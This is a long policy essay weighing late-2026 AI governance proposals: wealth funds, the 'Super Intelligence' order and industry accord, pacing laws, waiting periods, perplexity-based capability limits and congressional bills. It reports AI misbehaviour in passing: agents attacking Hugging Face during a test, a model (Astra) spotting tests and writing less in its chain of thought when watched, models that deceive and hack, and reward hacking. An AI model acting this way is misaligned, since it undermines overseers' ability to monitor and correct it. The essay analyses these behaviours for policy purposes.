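In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with people who disagree with them about nearly everything beyond the next few years. Their co-authors had written the AI 2027 scenario and thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Even so, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreed on these points about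 policy:

- **Alignment:** Nobody has solved it, and it deserves more research. Developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other ways to control it.
- **Critical systems:** Today's AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.
- **Transparency:** Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need legal protection.
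- **Government expertise:** Governments need staff who can follow AI closely and evaluate models, especially where national security is involved.
- **Adoption:** Spreading AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits and shows people how AI fails.
- **Secret progress:** A rapid, hidden gain in AI capability would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The two sides still differ on how much alignment matters. The AI 2027 group thinks other controls will fail as AI becomes more superhuman, making alignment essential. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if systems that can do virtually everything the best people can were in use within ten years. They also agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 already make that forecast look doubtful, although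 people chose the problems it worked on.

Agreement has not led to much action. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal measures even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, where the two camps agree.

Since then, some people on different sides have also come to agree that humans must stay in control of AI research. Narayanan wrote in September that a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without meaningful human involvement, is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and thinks fears about recursive self-improvement have become extreme, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same target.

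A law of this kind would not need to define superintelligence, and it would rarely apply if Narayanan is right that research will always need people. It would need a good test of human involvement, because a company could have a researcher approve 500 experiments a day without understanding any of them. To tell whether people were really in control, an inspector would have to find out how often they rejected the AI's proposals and whether they could explain why.

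## Policies that accept the goal

Some policies leave companies free to pursue superintelligence and try to manage the consequences. OpenAI wants governments to spread the wealth that superintelligence would create. Meta wants to give the US government early copies of new models so officials can repair weak computer systems before criminals attack them. The Trump administration has asked developers to police themselves and adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.

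### OpenAI's economic proposals

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026. It covers a lot of ground, from faster construction of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), to treating access to AI as a basic need like literacy, according to The Decoder. These are its main economic proposals:

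| Proposal | What would start it | Who would pay | Its use if superintelligence never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | A law creating the fund | AI companies, in part | An ordinary national investment fund |
| Taxes on capital and AI returns | A change in tax law | Investors with large gains, companies, and perhaps users of automated labour | Ordinary tax policy, though a tax on AI returns might raise little |
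| Four-day-week trials | Employers who agree to take part | Employers, unless output per hour rises or the government subsidises them | Good wherever output per hour rises enough |
| Automatic safety nets | A measure of economic harm that passes a preset level | Taxpayers | Good in any recession |

The wealth fund would give every American citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. It would invest for the long term in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. To make much difference, it would have to be enormous. Paying 340 million people $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually, which would require a fund of $8.5 trillion earning a 4% return. At the same return, a 10% stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would pay each person about $12 a year.

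If superintelligence made the economy many times larger, the fund's investments would probably grow too, so it would pay out the most when people most needed the money. But the fund would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. A rule that halted a dangerous training run could lower every citizen's dividend. The fund would also pay nothing to foreigners, although they would share the risk.

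The tax proposals respond to a possible fall in revenue from taxes on wages. If AI does more of the work, wages may shrink while profits grow. OpenAI's suggestions, quoted in Fortune (2026), include higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes related to automated labour.

Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $80,000 a year with an AI system that costs $20,000 a year, and the worker finds no other job. At current American rates, the federal government loses roughly $21,000 a year in payroll and income tax. If the employer keeps the whole saving as profit, corporate tax recovers only about $14,000 of that. A worker who soon finds a similar job will pay similar tax, so the shortfall depends on AI causing lasting unemployment or lower pay.

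A tax on automated labour would be hard to define, since a spreadsheet also does work that clerks used to do. A tax on unusually high AI profits would avoid some of that difficulty and raise money only if the profits exist. Companies would still argue about which of their profits came from AI.

In the four-day-week trials, people would work 32 hours for the same pay as 40. Each hour of work would cost the employer 25% more, and output per hour would have to rise by 25% to keep total output the same. A software team with good AI tools might manage this. A hospital ward that needs one nurse present at all times could not, and it would need 5.25 nurses to cover the week instead of 4.2. The proposal suits ordinary AI better than superintelligence, because an employer with a superintelligent system might not need the software team at all.

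Automatic safety nets would start paying benefits without a new vote in Congress. The United States already has a small version, where states extend unemployment benefits when unemployment passes set levels. Choosing the measure that triggers payments is hard because the unemployment rate, which Anthropic's similar proposals use, misses people who have stopped looking for work or have taken a much worse job. The benefits would also be hard to pay for, because spending would rise just as taxes on wages were bringing in less. Giving five million more people $2,000 a month would cost $120 billion a year. The safety nets therefore depend on the new taxes or on borrowing.

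These proposals all assume that people stay in control of AI and can still tax the companies that own it. They would do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control. OpenAI's paper covers that danger separately, with plans for containing rogue AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

Critics in Goldman's April article called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They suspected that a company can look responsible by asking for grand reforms that no legislature will pass soon, while avoiding smaller rules that would bind it now. This was plausible because Trump had signed an order against "burdensome" state rules four months earlier, and his administration was unlikely to take up a national wealth fund or higher taxes on capital.

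The Next Web reported that Altman told Axios the paper was a starting point, not a prescription. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected draft legislation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would fight for a law that cost it money. A better defence is that some of the taxes would fall on OpenAI itself, though this is weak evidence of sincerity while the taxes have little chance of passing. OpenAI's November request for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability is a stronger defence, since those limits would apply to its main product.

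### Meta's early copies for the government

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg proposed that leading developers share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, with the US government and lend it technical staff. Government engineers would use the copies to look for and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, before the finished model became available to everyone, including criminals.

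In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation to a fixed review period because he doesn't want to delay releases. He argues that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that holding American models back by a month could let foreign ones get ahead. He accepts that developers with a longer lead may sometimes be wise to take more time.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in June and releases it in August. The government would have one month to prepare if it received the finished model in July, or four if it received a checkpoint in April. The extra time would help, but the April copy will be weaker than the August one. Much of a model's skill at hacking may come from reinforcement learning, which usually happens late in training, so the early copy could miss security flaws that the finished model would find. Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it, and a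 small water company may need far more than four months to replace an old control system.

The plan could also help with dangers that arise before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because officials with a checkpoint could test for that kind of behaviour during training. Zuckerberg proposes that the government review models as well as use them, but he does not propose a power to stop training if officials find something alarming.

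This plan is in some tension with his argument that distributing superintelligence widely keeps everyone safe. For a while, only the government and the developer would have a powerful tool for breaking into computers. Each extra copy would also be another that a spy could steal. These risks seem acceptable for today's models, and better-defended infrastructure is worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives. The plan could be dangerous with a misaligned superintelligence, because officials would be using that system on the software that runs the power grid.

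### What "Super Intelligence" covers

President Trump has told the United Nations that the United States will "only encourage superintelligence". Since he signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, it has been unclear whether a statement like that refers to machines that outperform every human or to AI in general.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. The order's first section praises frontier systems that go far beyond what people imagined when the field of AI got its name. The second tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The definition in the third section covers all the technologies that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code calls artificial intelligence, not just frontier systems.

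That law covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). An email filter predicts which messages are junk, and a streaming service recommends films. Both are "Super Intelligence" under the order, though neither is close to superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

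The new name was meant to improve AI's public image, according to Hindustan Times, which cites a poll where 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The name has not caught on. In another poll, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

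The order has little direct legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, puts no obligations on private companies and contains no penalties. The order is more likely to cause trouble through future laws. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants Congress to ban superintelligence. If Congress passed a ban without defining the word, and a court borrowed the executive branch's definition, the ban would cover junk-mail filters. A court would probably reject that reading as absurd, but the dispute would give a company accused of building superintelligence a legal argument and perhaps a year's delay. Legislators can avoid this by writing their own definition.

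Public debate has no such remedy. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out before the order that the new name already had a technical meaning. The Department of Energy has since announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Giella found that half of the 12 projects still had "AI" in their names. A reader could easily conclude that the department is funding superintelligence. An official who wanted to warn that a company was close to building superintelligence would first have to explain that they weren't using the term in the government's usual sense.

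Some politicians have refused to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy".

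He has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, will soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and could face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. At present, a company that tells investors it works on superintelligence reveals something about its aims. If the rule survived, investors would learn much less from such statements, because every company that used a machine-learning tool would have to use nearly the same term.

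### The 60-day deadline

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a draft law defining "Super Intelligence". The draft had to reflect the abilities described in the order's first section and specify whether the new definition should change or replace the existing legal definition of AI.

No draft appears to have been published by 6 December. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so the adviser may have met the deadline privately or missed it. Either way, the broad definition remains in force.

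A narrower definition could end the confusion if it covered only systems that outperform the best people, because the government would again have separate words for AI and superintelligence. But it could add to the confusion if Congress used it to replace the existing definition, because some products, possibly including a hospital's tool for predicting sepsis, could drop out of laws written for all AI. The order's first section would be a poor basis for a legal test, because its description of systems that "amplify human ingenuity" also fits a pocket calculator.

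Only Congress can change the definition in the statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A definition written to suit Trump's rebranding therefore has little chance of passing.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day he signed the order. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The list does not include Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence, which both say they are building some form of superintelligence.

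The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
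3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

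The accord's best feature is that it covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that companies have not released. It was also quicker than legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same principles, is still before Congress.

But the accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance would also rather work with the companies than regulate them. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore hire a more lenient evaluator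 than its competitors do and still comply.

The accord sets no limit on capability either. A company would meet every commitment if it trained a model far beyond human ability, watched it closely, found no problems and reported this to its board. That would be true even if its tests were too weak to detect a model that was hiding its aims. If the tests do find a problem, the company has to fix it but can keep training in the meantime.

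Lawyers have identified some ways the promises could gain legal force. Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it broke its commitments, and that the SEC could act against a public company whose conduct made its promises materially misleading. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as the standard of reasonable care, even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission is the main federal agency for deception cases. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. That role could help him spot a broken promise, but he works for a president who wants the industry to police itself.

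The promise to set standards together carries a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies might therefore keep their shared standards vague to avoid being accused of conspiring.

### Compliance so far

It is too early to say whether the six companies have complied, because their first deadlines have not passed. Administration officials met their representatives on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that came out of the meeting:

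- **By 31 December 2026:** Each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord's dates make it easier to check. By January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) publicized the deadlines widely enough that missing one should be embarrassing. But hiring an auditor is the easy part, and the auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first they may have no agreed standards to audit against. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because a company can miss the date and still truthfully say it aimed to meet it.

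Some companies already do part of what the accord calls for. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Meta gave its independent directors power over release criteria in August, before there was an accord, so the accord cannot be credited with that change. It is hard to tell how much the accord influenced Anthropic and OpenAI. Its effect will be clearer at companies that had no such arrangements.

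The Super Intelligence Force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities by 1 February 2027, which is 120 days after 4 October and one day after the companies' last deadline. The Force could state in the report whether the government has seen any auditor's findings. Trump has shown at least some caution, remarking on 4 December that AI "might be too super" at times, according to Giella. But his administration has so far let the companies decide what being careful requires.

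## Policies that limit the pace of development

The White House Accord leaves companies free to improve their models as fast as they can. Under pacing, companies could still build more capable AI, but only at a speed that safety work can match.

Any limit on the pace of development needs a measure of progress, a threshold that triggers the limit, someone to decide when a company has reached it, and a condition for resuming. For example, a law might apply to any model whose score on a standard set of tests is 10% above that of the best model already in use. An inspector would check the score, and the company could not use the new model to develop its successor for three months.

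A rule that limits the pace of AI development has to restrict research inputs, such as computing power, or research methods, such as having AI do the work. Requiring a longer wait before public release would not limit the pace, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, because the company could keep improving its models in the meantime.

### Why people in the industry want a limit

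80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that companies that favour a slowdown keep going because every week one of them holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Voluntary restraint by one company also does little to slow the field. While Anthropic was putting off its next training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

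On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Such tools barely exist. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

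In September, Dario Amodei borrowed the letter's title for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

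In 2023, Amodei thought slowing AI development made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two to do so, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. This is a better argument for pacing than the speed of progress alone, because it includes a specific use for the extra time.

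His September plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He admitted that the second step needs government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with the call to slow down. President Trump dismissed it two days later and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

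### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November Amodei had an outline for a law. Common Dreams summarises most of its contents:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it judged unsafe.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with nearly the same access as employees would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described.
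4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models any more capable.

States could pass stricter laws in most of these areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care.

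Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would stop a company that didn't want to cooperate. A developer could write a risk report that answered every question without revealing anything useful. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own use. Evaluators inside the company would make it harder to pass off an uninformative report as adequate, so the first two principles depend largely on the third to be effective.

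The fifth principle is potentially the strictest, because a company that never met the safety threshold could never continue. How strict it is in practice depends on who sets the threshold and how. For example, a requirement to pass a test that today's models already pass would not slow any company down.

### The 60- to 90-day wait

Amodei would let developers keep using AI to help build AI, as long as people stay involved. The resulting delay would give people time to study a new model before it influences the next one. A model with a hidden fault could otherwise pass it on, for example by designing its successor's training badly.

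Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes the main terms of a proposed waiting period. It would apply to a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities and bar the company from using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

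How much a required 90-day wait would slow progress depends on what a company does in the meantime. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months, each twice as capable as the last, and has to wait 90 days each time.

If work on the next generation stops during the three-month wait, each cycle takes nine months instead of six. The company then completes 2.7 generations in two years instead of four, and without the wait it would have reached that point in 16 months. If the company has three months of other work to do anyway, such as setting up new computers, it can do that work during the wait without losing time.

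Most cases would fall in between, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Let *c* be the normal length of a cycle, *w* the wait, and *s* how many times as fast research goes with the new model as with the old one. The old model gets through *w* ÷ *s* months' worth of the work during the wait, so the cycle becomes

*c* + *w*(1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

If the new model makes research twice as fast, the cycle is 7.5 months.

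| During the wait | Length of a cycle | Generations in two years | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait required | 6 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| The wait overlaps with other work | 6 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| Research continues at half speed | 7.5 months | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| Research stops | 9 months | 2.7 | 6-fold |

If the 1.8-fold advantage that METR measured for a newer Claude model held for all AI research, a 90-day wait would delay each generation by 40 days. The advantage across all research is probably smaller, since much of the work doesn't depend on which model people use. So at present the wait would delay a company by a few weeks per generation.

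The formula also shows an advantage of the wait, which is that it slows development only a little while AI contributes little to research, and more as new models become more useful for it. Suppose AI eventually cut the cycle to one month, and older models were too weak to do much of the work. A three-month wait would then lengthen each cycle to four months, reducing the number of generations a year from 12 to three. However good AI becomes at research, a line of models that each help build the next can't go through more than about four generations a year.

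But the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be. If one generation were ten times as capable as the last, the company could still put it to work after three months. Ninety days is also a short time to understand a new model. METR needed 11 weeks just to estimate the speedup at Anthropic. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, it would take four generations for the waits to add up to one of the extra years that Amodei hoped for in September.

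The law would also have to define "significantly" more capable. If it applied to any model that scores at least 20% higher than its predecessor, two successive gains of 10% would add up to 21% without triggering the wait. Comparing each new model with the strongest one that has already completed a wait would prevent this.

Another gap concerns the purpose of the research. Anthropic's 14-day version of the rule exempts work on alignment and security, and a law would probably need a similar exemption, since keeping the best model away from safety research would be perverse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. The line between safety work and other research is often unclear, because a tool that finds errors in a model's training data, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

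A law could also make a wait easier to verify than Anthropic's present delay. The agency would not have to take the company's word, because evaluators inside the company could check records of who used the new model and for what. If they found violations, the agency could extend the wait.

### OpenAI's capability limits

Amodei's fourth principle restricts how a company may use a model once it exists. The two principles in OpenAI's statement of 30 November would stop a company from building the model: rising limits on capability, and proof of adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

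To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI chose this criterion because more capable models have become harder to monitor. 80,000 Hours gives the example of OpenAI's model Astra. Testers found that about half the time, it detected that it was in a test. When they told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A binding version of OpenAI's new proposal would presumably have prevented the release.

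OpenAI wants to define the limits by perplexity together with other tests. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, and so on for all *n* tokens.

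Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

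Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 in the first case. They also call this the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

### Pachocki's case for perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity to measure AI progress. Most tests become too easy as models improve, as those that suited GPT-2 had by the time of GPT-4, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. On the company's own computer code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

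Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A company that limits only the dangers it already tests for could miss these new abilities. He also thinks that AI might find many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research could keep up.

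He proposes that developers commit to staying above a certain perplexity until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

He admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers train and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Its lowest possible value is above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but researchers don't know what that value is.

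A regulator that set a limit of 0.68 would not know how much of the remaining possible improvement it was allowing, because the floor is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would achieve half of that improvement if the floor were 0.60, but about a sixth if it were 0.30.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

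His best evidence is from OpenAI's models. These are the figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same perplexity, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, that limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

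Kaplan also thinks companies would find the measure easy to game. Once its score determines what a company may build, the company has reason to change the score without changing the model. One easy way is to change how text is divided into tokens. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies do this differently, which affects their scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total negative log-likelihood of 60. If one divides it into 80 tokens and the other into 60, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.75 and the second 1.00. If scores below 0.80 were prohibited, only the first would be in breach. A standard that counted characters instead of tokens would prevent this, but companies would look for other ways to game it.

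A limit on pretraining could also make AI less safe by encouraging companies to use more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's newer models with more pretraining did slightly better on automated tests of alignment, where misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the improvement may be partly because stronger models are better at recognising tests.

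He is right that perplexity can't be the only limit, but OpenAI never proposed that. Perplexity's weaknesses matter less if it is used as an early warning. A developer knows a model's perplexity before starting reinforcement learning, so a low score could trigger closer inspection while the model is still relatively weak. Pretraining also matters more now than it did in the period Kaplan's examples come from. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2.

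Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. Most of these are in Amodei's plan. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but someone would have to decide what to do when the results conflict.

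The larger difference is over enforcement. Amodei wants a law that would let an agency extend waits and the government block models. OpenAI proposes shared standards that developers would commit to, but doesn't name anyone who could punish a company for breaking them. A company that crossed a limit would face criticism from its rivals, which might be about to cross it too.

### Three bills in Congress

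Three bills before Congress would create an enforcer, in each case a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | No general requirement, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
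| **Who tests** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Limit on capability growth** | None | None | The regulator could impose one |
| **Status on 4 December 2026** | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, with no Republican sponsor | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight of research, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

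Going by METR's estimate, a limit set at Anthropic's pace before October 2025 would roughly halve the company's present rate of progress. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but less effective, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that applied only from that level up would have missed them.

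The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, at about the same time as time horizons would reach a working year on METR's trend.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. That version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would have overridden many state laws. Trahan's revision lets states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte has not joined it.

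A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would apparently not have applied to that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

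No bill is close to becoming law. Any that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be introduced again. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The new Democratic majorities would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them, by Lau and colleagues' count of seats.

### Who gains from a speed limit

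Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules only the largest developers can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. This worry is reasonable for audits and paperwork but weaker for the waiting period, which applies to models well ahead of earlier ones. It therefore slows the leaders first and gives the companies behind them time to catch up.

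Le Pogam's better point is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can extend a wait indefinitely could favour one company over another, or do whatever the president asks. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court, though this would slow its decisions.

Another doubt is whether Anthropic would support the law that its chief executive describes. ETV Bharat noted that Amodei first called for a slowdown while METR was at the company measuring its acceleration. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, calls the November essay very good but says that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock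 predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills, and its response to the SAFE AI Act will be an early test of that prediction.

### Limiting intelligence or limiting control

Some critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think governments should restrict AI systems' power to act rather than their intelligence. Luuk (2026) largely agrees in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, and would also keep dangerous knowledge from these systems.

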